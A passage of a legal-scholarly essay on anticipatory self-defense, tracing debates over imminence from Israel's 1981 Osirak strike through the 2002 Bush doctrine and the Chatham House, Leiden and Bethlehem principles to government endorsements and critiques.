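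Blum's best legal authority was Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June, Iraq's delegate read out the words that Blum had omitted from the quotation. Waldock had required a state to take a grave menace to the United Nations, and had allowed it to strike first only if the UN's action was "obstructed, delayed or inadequate" and the attack had become "manifestly imminent" under the *Caroline* standard. Israel had met neither condition.

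Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave evidence the same morning. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In January 1981 his inspectors had accounted for all of its nuclear material, including about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from France. Eklund saw two ways Iraq could divert material. It could remove fuel, which inspectors would detect by counting the elements, or it could surround the core with uranium to breed perhaps 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. A uranium blanket of that size would be visible to an inspector. Israel had also alleged a secret laboratory beneath the reactor, first at 40 meters and then at four. Eklund said the agency knew the space well and that it housed machinery for the control rods.

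This was strong evidence about the installations Iraq had declared, but it could not show what Iraq meant to do later or what it might build where inspectors never went. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret program to enrich uranium, which the 2002 Strategy cited as "irrefutable proof" of Iraq's designs. Much of that program dated from after the Israeli raid. The discovery makes Begin's suspicion of Saddam Hussein look better founded than it did in 1981, but it also suggests that bombing a reactor may push a program into secrecy without ending it.

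The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, backed by all fifteen members, condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It called on Israel to refrain from such acts or threats in future and to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. It also considered Iraq entitled to redress and affirmed its right to a peaceful nuclear program. The resolution quoted only Article 2(4) and did not mention Article 51 or explain why Israel's plea had failed, so the reasons have to be found in the speeches.

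Mexico's delegate, who was presiding, said that a state could not plead self-defense "when no armed attack has taken place" and that the Charter had abolished preventive war. Uganda also insisted on proof of an armed attack, though the International Court of Justice later found that Uganda's own campaign in Congo had "essentially preventative" aims. Ireland told the UN Security Council that it was deeply worried by Israel's claim to a right to act in the same way again. Britain found no instant or overwhelming necessity.

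The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave a narrower reason, telling the UN Security Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it had "failed to exhaust peaceful means". She also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She did not mention imminence in either of her speeches that day. On her reasoning, Israel might have had a better case if it had tried diplomacy for longer, even with an Iraqi bomb still years away. Her vote therefore counts against the Bush doctrine less than the unanimous result suggests. But she treated necessity as a strict condition, and the drafters of the 2002 doctrine barely discussed it.

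### What Washington and London claimed for Iraq in 2003

The Bush administration published its doctrine in September 2002 and invaded Iraq the following March. As policy, the war largely put the doctrine into practice. Bordelon cites speeches by Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, that suggested self-defense as a justification. But when the United States and the United Kingdom reported to the Security Council on 20 March 2003, they relied on the Council's earlier resolutions to justify the invasion.

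The United States and Britain based their legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 on three Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 (1990) authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire, including an Iraqi duty to give up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Resolution 1441 (November 2002) found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments claimed that the breach suspended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 authorization. Washington added in its letter to the Council that the operation was necessary to defend the United States, but it did not base an argument on Article 51. Britain did not claim self-defense in its letter.

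The revival argument was weak. Neither government had persuaded the Council to authorize the invasion expressly, and Bordelon notes that other states had not accepted earlier American claims to implied authority against Iraq. Still, both governments preferred a contested reading of old resolutions to a new theory of self-defense. A lawyer who cites the 2003 war as state practice supporting preventive force has to explain why neither letter claimed such a right.

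Britain's reason is on record in a confidential opinion that Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general and the government's chief legal adviser, sent Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003. The government published it two years later. Goldsmith accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack if force is necessary and proportionate. He allowed that what is imminent may depend on the circumstances, and that terrorism or a nuclear threat might call for different considerations, but he insisted on "some degree of imminence". He knew that the United States was arguing for a broad right to pre-empt future danger. He understood this to mean more than a proportionate response to an imminent attack, and if so, he thought no such doctrine "exists or is recognised in international law".

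Goldsmith gave this advice to the prime minister of the United States' closest ally less than two weeks before the two countries went to war together. Because it was private, and a broader answer would have been convenient for the prime minister, it is unusually good evidence of what a government's lawyers believed. Goldsmith found a "reasonable case" for reviving the 1990 authority, but he called a further resolution the safest course and warned that a court might well disagree. Although this argument had nothing to do with self-defense, it also raised the question of who may judge. Goldsmith reported that the Americans thought each state could decide for itself whether Iraq had breached the ceasefire, and that he knew of no other state that agreed.

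### The answer from the United Nations

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, responded to the quarrel over Iraq by appointing a High-level Panel of sixteen former ministers, diplomats and officials, among them Brent Scowcroft, who had been national security adviser to Bush's father. The panel's 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, accepted force against an imminent attack. It then considered threats that are real but not imminent, such as a state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons with allegedly hostile intent.

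*A More Secure World*, the 2004 report of the UN High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, fairly sets out the argument that some harms are so great that a state cannot risk waiting, and that an early strike may do less damage than a late one, for instance by avoiding fallout from a working reactor. The panel replied that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council, which can authorize it. If the Council declines, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and for considering force again later. The panel thought it too dangerous to global order to let individual states act preventively on their own, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and it opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51.

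Annan made the same division in his report *In Larger Freedom* (2005). He wrote that individual states could act against imminent threats under Article 51, and that the Council could deal with "latent" ones, by preventive force if necessary. He asked the Council to adopt criteria for authorizing force, such as the seriousness of the threat and the chance of success.

At the World Summit in September 2005, governments adopted an Outcome document that did not mention imminent or latent threats. It reaffirmed that the Charter was "sufficient to address the full range of threats" to peace and that the Council had the authority to mandate coercive action. The wording does not support the Bush doctrine, which assumed that the existing rules needed adapting. But it does not endorse the panel's view of imminent attack either, and a government that reads Article 51 strictly could accept it without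 conceding anything.

### Who judges, and what waiting costs

Critics of the doctrine often object that it makes each state the judge of its own cause. That objection is not enough by itself, because an invaded state also decides for itself whether to fight. But other governments can check an invaded state's claim, and even an imminent attack may leave them evidence such as fueled missiles, troop movements or intercepted orders. If a state doesn't have to show when or where an attack would come, it can rely only on the enemy's capabilities and its own reading of the enemy's intentions. Every well-armed state has the capabilities to attack, and even a rich intelligence service can badly misjudge them, as happened with Iraq in 2003.

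Mexico's delegate made this point in 1981, warning against letting a state act whenever it feels threatened within a sphere of security it has defined for itself. In April 2003, soon after the Iraq war began, India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that India had a better case for preemptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. The 2002 argument could also justify a first strike by a potential target. A government that hears a stronger rival announce a policy of striking first has grounds to fear an attack at an uncertain time and place.

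The best argument for striking before a threat is imminent is that waiting can make defense impossible, and the High-level Panel did not fully answer it. The panel said that if a threat is not imminent, there must be time left, but a state may lose the chance to prevent an attack long before the attack would come. Israel believed that its chance to destroy Osirak safely would last only weeks, while Iraq was perhaps years from having a bomb. Going back to the Security Council later, as the panel advised, would not have restored that chance. A state also cannot count on the Council when a permanent member protects its enemy. Governments have made the same argument about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

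But a state that loses its chance to destroy a weapon has not yet been attacked, and it may still be able to deter its enemy. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, when many of them thought Mao Zedong reckless. They decided against it, China tested a bomb in 1964, and deterrence has held since. The case for preventive force therefore depends heavily on the claim that a particular enemy cannot be deterred. The 2002 National Security Strategy asserted this about a whole class of governments without showing it for any of them.

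As written, the doctrine fails, mainly because it leaves other states no way to tell a justified strike from a pretext. A narrower claim is harder to dismiss, in which a state shows that an enemy has decided to attack, that deterrence and diplomacy will not stop the attack, and that the last effective chance to act is passing. Goldsmith's remark that a nuclear threat may affect what counts as imminent leaves some room for this argument. Israel's strike on Osirak would still not qualify. Israel could give a date for the reactor's start, but its evidence that Iraq would attack came largely from Saddam Hussein's hostility and reported words, and it had no evidence of when an attack would come.

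## The Chatham House and Leiden principles: force only against imminent attacks

In 2003 Lord Goldsmith advised Tony Blair that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but must rely on other means or on the Security Council against a more distant threat. The UN's High-level Panel endorsed this view the next year. It falls between the strict reading of Article 51 and the Bush doctrine. But "imminent" is hard to define when the enemy is a terrorist cell or has nuclear weapons. Two groups of experts tried to define it for such cases, one in London in 2005 and one at Leiden, in the Netherlands, in 2010.

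### Who wrote the two texts

*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) sets out seven principles drafted by Elizabeth Wilmshurst's program at Chatham House, a London institute for the study of international affairs. Wilmshurst had resigned from the Foreign Office's legal team in March 2003 because she thought the invasion of Iraq unlawful. Before drafting the principles, her program sent a questionnaire to a small group of lawyers and international relations scholars and discussed the answers with them. The thirteen participants all worked in Britain, and one, Sir Michael Wood, was still the Foreign Office's legal adviser. They wanted to state the existing law clearly while governments argued over whether terrorism and weapons of mass destruction had made it outdated. Wilmshurst cautioned that the principles did not necessarily represent every participant's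 views. The journal version, *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force* (2006), presented them as the rules "properly understood", a phrase from the High-level Panel.

The Leiden project began in April 2007 with a conference on terrorism and international law, which the Dutch foreign ministry supported. About thirty experts took part, working in three groups from 2008. In April 2010 the organizers gave their advice to the foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen. *Leiden Policy Recommendations on Counter-terrorism and International Law* (Schrijver and van den Herik 2010) collects the results. Each expert endorsed only the recommendations of their own group. Wood co-chaired the group on the use of force, so the resemblance between the London and Leiden texts is not independent confirmation of either.

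### What they count as imminent

The fourth Chatham House principle allows a state to use force against a threatened attack only if the attack is "imminent". Imminence cannot be judged "by reference to a temporal criterion only", so a state may also weigh how much harm the attack would do, whether the attacker has the means to carry it out, and how much warning there is likely to be. The state must still wait until "any further delay would result in an inability" to defend itself effectively.

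That last condition is a restrained form of the last-window argument. A state must satisfy it in addition to the others, and the second principle requires an actual threat from an attacker with both the intention and the capability to attack. The government in the earlier example, whose neighbor will have its missiles in deep bunkers within a year, is losing its chance to destroy them. But it has no sign that the neighbor has decided to fire, so it may not bomb the factory.

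The commentary is looser. Wilmshurst wrote there that "necessity will determine imminence", meaning that a state must be able to act before it is too late. On its own, that sentence would define imminence as the last chance to act, instead of treating the last chance as a limit on it. A state with poor surveillance or a small territory would then have a wider right to strike first, because it runs out of chances sooner. The drafters accepted this for territory, listing the victim's geography as a relevant factor. Malcolm Shaw, one of the participants, had pointed out that Russia or China could absorb a first attack and regroup, while a smaller country might have to act early, as Israel perhaps did in 1967.

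Under the Leiden test, whether an attack is imminent depends on its immediacy, nature and gravity. The state must have "a reasonable and objective basis" for believing that the attack will happen, and waiting must risk leaving the state unable to prevent it. The Chatham House list of factors does not include immediacy, so timing probably matters more under the Leiden test.

Neither group explained how the gravity of a threat should affect imminence. A nuclear threat could allow a state to act earlier, or to act on weaker evidence. The Chatham House commentary leans toward the second reading. It holds that possessing weapons of mass destruction without hostile intent does not justify force, but it treats "the difficulty of determining intent" and the catastrophic consequences of a mistake as relevant to imminence. This is probably its most permissive passage, because a rival's intent is the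 hardest thing for a government to prove.

Both sets of principles make necessity a separate requirement from imminence. The Chatham House principles allow force only when a state has "no practical alternative" that is likely to work, and under the Leiden principles force is unnecessary if the police can deal with the threat. Wilmshurst acknowledged that imminence might be only a part of necessity, as Thomas Oakley later argued, but her Chatham House group kept imminence as a separate term to stress that striking first requires an especially strong justification.

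Both groups rejected preventive force. The Chatham House drafters found "no basis in international law" for a right to respond to threats that might materialize some day. They considered it a "fatal flaw" that nobody could judge afterward whether such force had been lawful. According to Schrijver and van den Herik, only the Security Council could authorize force "before a threat has crystallized".

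### Narrower than 2002, looser than Webster

The Chatham House and Leiden principles are only partly a restrictive restatement of the law. They are more restrictive than the 2002 National Security Strategy, mainly on the question of intent. The Bush administration wanted to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, and both groups of experts also allowed for an attack on an unknown date. But they did not allow for uncertainty about whether anyone intended to attack at all.

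Both sets of principles are looser than Daniel Webster's test, which required a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation". They expect a government to weigh its intelligence and consider the alternatives, and under the Leiden text it should normally go to the Security Council first. The Chatham House principles nevertheless hold states to the *Caroline* requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the document's own list of factors. Sir Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of international relations who took part in the Chatham House project, thought Webster's phrase a poor guide because governments usually debate such crises at length, and a rule against deliberation discourages them from checking the evidence. He also doubted, as Craig Forcese later would, that the *Caroline* was mainly a case of striking first.

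"Restatement" is also a generous description, because the drafters presented some disputed points as law. Wilmshurst treated any use of armed force by a state as an armed attack and rejected the International Court of Justice's higher threshold as "not generally accepted".

### Disagreement among the London participants

Two sentences in the commentary on imminence come from the questionnaire answers that Chatham House published with the principles. The sentence rejecting a purely temporal test came almost word for word from Daniel Bethlehem, a Cambridge lawyer who later wrote his own principles. The next sentence, "There must exist a circumstance of irreversible emergency", came from Gerry Simpson of the London School of Economics, who wanted to keep Webster's standard and opposed widening the word "imminent". Government lawyers and critics can therefore both quote the commentary in support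 of their positions.

Bethlehem wanted a more permissive standard than the final text. He would have replaced imminence with reasonable foreseeability when the threatened attack was catastrophic. Christopher Greenwood, later an ICJ judge, objected to a public statement Goldsmith made in April 2004, which he took to require that an attack actually be imminent. He preferred a standard of reasonable suspicion, provided the evidence would convince a detached bystander. James Gow, who taught international relations at King's College London, argued that governments would sometimes have to act on doubtful evidence. For example, he expected any American administration to use force, or help Israel use it, before Iran acquired a nuclear weapons capability, and he regarded this as self-defense because waiting would be too late. The principles do not support that conclusion without evidence that Iran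 intended to attack.

Colin Warbrick of Durham University took a stricter view. He would have dropped imminence and asked only whether an attack had begun, which is a question about military events rather than predictions. Goldsmith had said that a state could act on evidence of further imminent terrorist attacks without knowing where they would come or exactly what form they would take. Warbrick replied that an attack has to be a concrete prospect before anyone can call it imminent. He added that even the far greater destruction possible in the Cold War had not overridden the ban on force.

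Warbrick's criticism is strongest against the idea that the gravity of a threat can substitute for evidence of it, because a government can imagine a grave attack by almost any enemy. It is weaker against the requirement that an attacker have a real plan and the means to carry it out. The permissive critics have a better case on the limits of intelligence. A terrorist plot may be detectable only briefly, and a state that insists on certainty will often not learn the date of an attack until it happens. But Bethlehem's "reasonable foreseeability" would let states substitute the size of a danger for proof that anyone intends it, much as the 2002 Strategy did.

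### Attacks by armed groups

Both groups accepted that a state can defend itself against an armed group even if no government sent the armed group. They required the attack to be large-scale, a condition the London drafters did not impose on attacks by states. Schrijver and van den Herik explained that the threshold is higher because the force will fall on the country where the armed group operates, which may have done nothing wrong. They allowed the victim to count together a series of attacks by the same group from the same territory.

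Before using force against an armed group in another country, a state must seek the consent of that country's government, unless the government is "unable or unwilling" to deal with the group. If the group has not yet attacked, the Chatham House Principles allow force without consent only in "the most compelling emergency", because the government is entitled to deal with the group in its own way. Neither text permits force against the government's army simply because the group is on its territory.

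The Leiden experts were too confident when they described it as "now well accepted" that an armed group's attack can trigger self-defense. Nine years later, O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, still called the question "one of the major debates of contemporary international law".

### What other scholarly bodies concluded

The Institut de Droit International's *Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* (2007), a resolution adopted in Santiago by an association of leading international lawyers, sets a stricter test. A state may defend itself against an "actual or manifestly imminent armed attack", and only if it has no lawful alternative in practice. The Institut listed no factors, such as gravity or capability, that might stretch the meaning of "imminent". It found no basis for "preventive" self-defense and left the use of force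 against a mere threat of attack to the Security Council. On armed groups it offered only "preliminary responses". A victim state may act against a state that directs or controls the group, or against a group in an area outside any state's jurisdiction. For the common case of a group operating from a country that does not control it, the Institut mentioned only that country's duty to cooperate.

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) came from a committee chaired by Wood, with Noam Lubell as rapporteur and members from about twenty countries, including Russia, Japan and Brazil. The committee accepted that a state that has already suffered an armed attack may use force to prevent further attacks if the enemy has only paused. It ruled out an all-out war to destroy the enemy, and it kept this right separate from the debate over striking before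 any attack has occurred. The distinction gives governments a reason to describe a feared attack as the next in a series, because force is then easier to justify. The committee also thought that the customary right and the Charter right should no longer differ in substance, which weakens any claim that a broader right from 1842 survives alongside Article 51.

*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham 2024) is the work of a group convened by Yoram Dinstein and the American law professor John Norton Moore. Dinstein withdrew in 2023, a few months before his death. The drafters found that state practice supports force against an imminent attack, but that the meaning of "imminent" was still in dispute. Factors such as a closing window of opportunity to act, they reported, "have not been agreed upon" even among states that accept anticipatory self-defense.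 The drafters had no doubt that preventive force, used against a threat that is not imminent, is unlawful, but nearly twenty years after the Chatham House Principles they were not ready to state the broader definition of imminence as law.

### A bomb with no date

Suppose an armed group in a neighboring country keeps half a ton of explosives in a warehouse. The group's leaders promise to blow up the main railway station in the threatened state's capital, but nobody knows when they plan to do it. The promise is in a recording that the state's intelligence service believes is genuine.

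Suppose an armed group in a neighboring state is preparing a bomb attack in a warehouse and has both the intention and the means to carry it out, but the date is unknown. Under the Chatham House Principles, the attack would be large enough, and the missing date does not rule out self-defense, because bombers seldom give notice. The state must still judge whether this is its last chance to stop the attack. It has to wait while its agents can watch the warehouse. If the group starts loading trucks and the agents expect to lose them, delay may leave the state unable to stop the attack. The state must also have asked the neighbor to raid the warehouse. If the neighbor refuses or cannot reach the place, and will not consent to outside help, a strike on the warehouse may be lawful, but a strike on the neighbor's army barracks would not be.

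The Leiden Recommendations lead to much the same result but add more steps. The state should normally go to the Security Council unless there is no time or the Council is plainly unable to act. The state's analysts have to conclude that an attack *will* come, so they must consider whether the recording is a bluff. Afterward the government should publish as much of its evidence as it can.

The outcome differs under the other standards. Under the 2002 Strategy, the state could probably bomb the warehouse while its agents still had it under watch. Under the Institut's resolution, the state would struggle to show that an attack without a date was "manifestly" imminent, and the resolution has no clear rule for a group that the neighbor does not control. On the strict reading of Article 51, the state would have to wait until the attack had begun, perhaps when the trucks set out for the station.

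If the recording is two years old and the trucks are loading, the group has the means and the state's last chance to act is passing, but the evidence of intent is stale. Neither text specifies how strong that evidence has to be. Greenwood's standard of reasonable suspicion might allow a strike. Roberts wanted plans and active preparations for an attack, and the trucks could just be moving the group's stock.

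## The Bethlehem principles and imminence judged by context

When Chatham House drafted its principles in 2005, Sir Daniel Bethlehem argued for a more permissive test than the group adopted. In 2006 he succeeded Sir Michael Wood as principal legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, and until May 2011 he advised ministers on the cases that the London and Leiden texts left open, where the evidence of a plot is good but incomplete. His 2012 paper, *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, proposed sixteen principles for those cases. The American, British and Australian governments later adopted his account of imminence, in places almost word for word.

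### Where the principles came from

Bethlehem published a short note in the *American Journal of International Law*, without commentary on the principles. He observed that lawyers had publicly debated self-defense against armed groups for years, while governments had discussed the same questions privately. He had joined these private talks with legal advisers from the foreign ministries, defense ministries and armed forces of "a number of states" with operational experience, but he did not name the states. He took sole responsibility for the principles and wrote that they did not reflect the settled view of any government.

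Bethlehem also claimed that the private discussions carry "particular weight" in forming customary law, insofar as they shape what states do. This seems doubtful, because other governments can object to a letter to the Security Council but not to a view that a few legal advisers share in a closed meeting. Publishing the principles partly solved this problem, since other governments could then read and dispute them. Ashley Deeks wrote on the legal site Lawfare in January 2013 that almost every question about using force against armed groups is disputed and that Bethlehem had avoided none of them.

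Some of the British debate had been public. In its 2002–03 session the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that governments should reconsider the notion of imminence in light of new threats. Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords in April 2004 that the concept "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats", though he rejected force against a more remote threat. The committee, which had taken written evidence from Bethlehem, then urged great caution. It asked how the government would persuade its allies to keep any wider doctrine to a "threat of catastrophic attack". Bethlehem's 2012 principles do not include that limit. The scale of an attack is one consideration among several, so a state may strike first to prevent a small attack if the other considerations are strong enough.

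### Sixteen principles about armed groups

The principles cover only the decision to use force in self-defense against attacks by armed groups ("nonstate actors"), not the conduct of fighting afterward. Bethlehem left any right of self-defense in other circumstances untouched. A government that applies his test to a rival state's army or weapons program therefore has to explain why the test should apply there. States can usually deter or negotiate with another government because it has territory, ministers and armed forces to lose, while the armed groups Bethlehem was writing about often have none of these.

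The opening principles are conventional. A state may defend itself against an actual or imminent attack by an armed group, but only as a last resort and with force that is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Several later principles concern the country where the group operates, including when a state may strike there without that country's consent.

The provisions in between widen the right of self-defense. Under the fourth principle, an armed attack can be a series of attacks that form "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity". A state may treat people as acting together if it has a reasonable and objective basis for doing so. The attackers include planners and people whose material support is so essential that they can be said to be taking a direct part. To target a supporter, a state needs evidence that is "strong" as well as reasonable and objective.

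Principle 8 deals with imminence. It requires a state to consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- how probable an attack is
- whether the expected attack would belong to a concerted pattern of attacks
- how large the attack would probably be, and how much harm it would do if nobody stopped it
- how likely it is that the state will have other opportunities to defend itself effectively with less serious harm to bystanders

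Bethlehem added that a state may conclude that an attack is imminent without specific evidence of where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion. He took most of this from Goldsmith's 2004 statement.

The 2002 National Security Strategy accepted self-defense even when the date of the expected attack was unknown. Neither Goldsmith nor Bethlehem mentioned an unknown date. Principle 8 is more cautious than the Strategy because immediacy is still a factor, but a distant date does not rule out a finding of imminence.

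Two of Bethlehem's footnotes make the test stricter than the list suggests. A "reasonable and objective basis" means that credible information, including everything reasonably available, supports the conclusion "with a high degree of confidence". He also defined "threatening" as conduct that the attackers are capable of completing and intend to complete. He therefore kept the intent requirement that the Chatham House drafters had insisted on, but he put it in a note to other principles. Principle 8 itself mentions only probability.

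The high standard of proof constrains governments less than it seems to. A government must be highly confident that an attack is imminent, but it decides what counts as imminent by weighing the five considerations. It could be highly confident that an attack is moderately probable, would be very destructive and belongs to a pattern. Whether that makes the attack imminent is a matter of judgment, which better intelligence would not settle.

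### A planner and a farmhouse

Suppose a man has organized two bombings in a country's capital in the past three years, killing forty people. He lives abroad, where the local police cannot reach him. An informant reports that he is recruiting for a third attack, but nobody knows the target, and analysts think he needs at least six months. Tonight he is driving alone on an empty mountain road, but tomorrow he will move into a crowded apartment building for the winter.

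The immediacy of the threat counts against a strike because the attack is months away. The pattern of attacks and the scale of his earlier bombings count in favor. The chance to avoid killing bystanders counts heavily in favor, because any later strike would probably kill some of his neighbors.

The probability of another attack depends on the period a government chooses, and Principle 8 does not specify one. If the planner continues at his past rate of two attacks in three years, and they come at random, the chance of at least one more is a little over 1 percent in the next week, about 49 percent in the next year and about 96 percent in the next five years. Another attack by any active armed group becomes nearly certain over a long enough period, and a government that looks five years ahead will find almost every such group's next attack probable.

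Bethlehem did not rank or weigh the considerations. Only the first mentions how soon the attack will come, and the scale of an attack has no bearing on its date. Two competent legal advisers could therefore agree on all the facts about the planner and still reach opposite conclusions.

The last consideration can also give the wrong result. Suppose instead that it is Wednesday, and the planner's two recruits are in a farmhouse across the border with a finished bomb that they plan to use at a stadium on Saturday. The farmer's children are in the house, but tomorrow the recruits will drive the bomb through empty country, where the state can stop them without hurting anyone else. Under Principle 8, this better opportunity counts against calling the attack imminent. But the attack is three days away whether or not a safer chance to stop it comes tomorrow. The safer chance is a reason to wait,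 so it belongs under necessity, which Bethlehem's second principle already covers.

### What governments adopted

American officials had publicly argued for a more flexible standard before Bethlehem published his principles. In September 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said at Harvard Law School that al-Qaeda did not mass troops on borders and could strike with little notice. He said a more flexible understanding of imminence might therefore be appropriate, and that more of America's partners were coming to agree, but he did not give a test for imminence. His remark about partners fits Bethlehem's account of private talks between governments, though neither man identified the governments.

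Two weeks later an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen whom the administration accused of planning attacks. Eric Holder, the attorney general, defended the legality of such killings at Northwestern University in March 2012, though he did not mention the strike on Awlaki. He said the government could kill a citizen who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda abroad if the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack, capture was not feasible and the operation followed the law of war. To judge imminence, officials would consider the window of opportunity to act, the harm to civilians if they missed that window and the chance of preventing future disastrous attacks.

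Holder was mainly discussing the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking a citizen's life without due process of law, so his speech is only indirect evidence of what the United States thought Article 51 allowed. He also applied the word "imminent" to a person, whereas the *Caroline* debate had been about attacks.

A leaked Justice Department white paper on the same subject, which NBC News published in February 2013, relaxed the test much further. It did not require clear evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future. If a leader had recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and nothing suggested that he had given them up, his part in al-Qaeda's continuing campaign would support the conclusion that he was still an imminent threat.

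In the *Oil Platforms* case the ICJ required the state that used force to prove that it had suffered an armed attack. The white paper reverses this burden of proof. A past role creates a presumption that only evidence of withdrawal can overturn, and a man in hiding has no obvious way to supply that evidence. Bethlehem's test is stricter, because a concerted pattern is only one of its considerations and the state needs a reasonable basis for expecting another attack. But a government that gave the pattern enough weight could reach nearly the same result. In May 2013 Obama described the targets of American strikes as terrorists who posed a "continuing and imminent threat", which leaves unclear when such a threat would stop being imminent.

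Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, adopted Bethlehem's list by name in a speech to the American Society of International Law in April 2016. He used its five considerations and its statement about missing details. Unlike Holder, he was speaking about Article 51. He also claimed that once a state is lawfully fighting a group, it need not reassess imminence before each strike. On that view, which later became important in the dispute over Iran, the list governs only the first strike against a group. The American law professor Jack Goldsmith soon accused the administration of adopting Bush's doctrine, and Bethlehem publicly disagreed.

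Britain followed in January 2017. In a speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Attorney General Jeremy Wright endorsed the five considerations as the government's approach to imminent attacks by armed groups. He presented them as an application of existing law, including Goldsmith's 2004 statement, and kept the British rule against using force to meet remote threats. So Britain accepted the same list as Washington, but without calling the law new or dropping the need to show imminence for later strikes.

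Australia's attorney-general, George Brandis, endorsed a similar approach in a lecture at the University of Queensland in April 2017. He added that a state may act when the attacker is "clearly committed" to an armed attack and the victim will lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively unless it acts. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, had used nearly the same words. Brandis's formula is clearer than Principle 8 because it requires both conditions, so a state may not act against an attacker who isn't committed to an attack, however great the danger.

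The three endorsements are evidence of *opinio juris*, since senior legal officers gave them in public. But the three countries are close allies that share intelligence. Bethlehem did not disclose whether he consulted their lawyers. If he did, the governments were partly endorsing their own private views.

### The replies of 2013

Bethlehem had written that he wanted a wider debate, and the *American Journal of International Law* published a series of replies in 2013.

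Wilmshurst and Wood, who had both taken part in the Chatham House project, referred back to its 2005 principles, which were stricter than Bethlehem's. The Chatham House principles allowed a state to strike first only if it was about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Bethlehem's 2012 principles made the loss of opportunities one consideration that others could outweigh, and made the safety of bystanders part of that consideration. Under the Chatham House text, the state could not kill the planner on the mountain road if its police still had a good chance of breaking up his plot.

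In *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense*, Akande and Liefländer (2013) found the exact content of all three concepts "somewhat unclear" and reviewed the questions that Bethlehem's principles left open. They rightly discussed the concerted pattern separately from the nature, probability and scale of an attack, because the pattern describes what a group has already done rather than the attack a state fears. However, a history of attacks makes another one more likely, and Bethlehem had already included probability, so a group's record can be counted twice.

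The ICJ said in *Oil Platforms* that necessity is "strict and objective". In their discussion of necessity and proportionality, Akande and Liefländer thought wider state practice gave reason to read this "with a grain of salt", so they were not defending the strictest reading of the law. They objected that lawyers could not apply Bethlehem's terms with confidence, which is a serious problem for principles he meant for officials making urgent decisions.

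Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame objected that international law already gave governments clear principles for using force against armed groups. Her objection is strong if one accepts the strict reading of Article 51. It will not persuade governments that have always claimed a right to act against imminent attacks, because the existing rules do not define "imminent".

Michael Glennon, an American professor of international law, argued that the principles put the legal opinions of powerful states in place of the practice of all states, and that Bethlehem had mistaken a division among governments for a division among scholars. This seems the most damaging criticism of the principles as a statement of custom. Bethlehem had asked lawyers to imagine a state with opposing interests using the same rule, and he wrote that no principle should serve only "one state, or small group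 of states". That was a good standard, but he had tested his principles in conversation with legal advisers from states that had experience of such operations. Governments more likely to find foreign drones over their own territory might have given different answers.

Gabor Rona and Raha Wala, of the advocacy group Human Rights First, opposed what they considered a radical rewriting of the *jus ad bellum*. The dispute matters to terrorism suspects, whose treatment their organization worked on. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law normally lets officials kill only to prevent an immediate threat to life. A looser meaning of "imminent" in the law of self-defense could easily spread to that rule, particularly when officials describe a person rather than an attack as imminent.

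Dire Tladi, who then worked for South Africa's foreign ministry, left Principle 8 aside in *The Nonconsenting Innocent State* (2013). He objected to Principle 12, under which a state may sometimes strike an armed group on the territory of a government that is not responsible for the attack and has not consented. Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian diplomat, doubted that new principles were necessary and thought the law already usefully distinguished a host state's responsibility for an armed group's attacks from the victim's right to defend itself. Both men, who have since become judges of the International Court of Justice, had represented governments outside the group that later endorsed Bethlehem's list, which supports Glennon's point that states themselves were divided.

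Bethlehem (2013), in *Principles of Self-Defense*, welcomed the debate but wrote that he did not "agree with much that has been said". He emphasized that nothing in the principles excludes human rights law where it applies, which partly answers the worry raised by Rona and Wala's side of the debate. He also pointed to earlier work at Chatham House and Leiden. Both groups had accepted that imminence depends on more than time, which supports him, but they had also required that the state would otherwise lose its last chance to act, and their work does not support him on that point.

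### What a closing window measures

The last window of opportunity is the most important idea in this dispute, and it is older than Bethlehem's article. Israel relied on it to justify bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981. The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt gave the argument its best-known modern form, which is that a state may act during its last chance to stop an attack that is almost certain to come. Bethlehem cited Schmitt's 2002 paper on counterterrorism in his reply. Critics answer that a defender's last chance to act doesn't show how close the attack is.

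Imminence in the ordinary sense concerns the date of an attack, while the last-window argument concerns the last date on which the defending state can effectively prevent it. That date depends partly on factors unrelated to the enemy's plans, such as the range of the defender's aircraft, the weather or an ally's permission to use its airspace.

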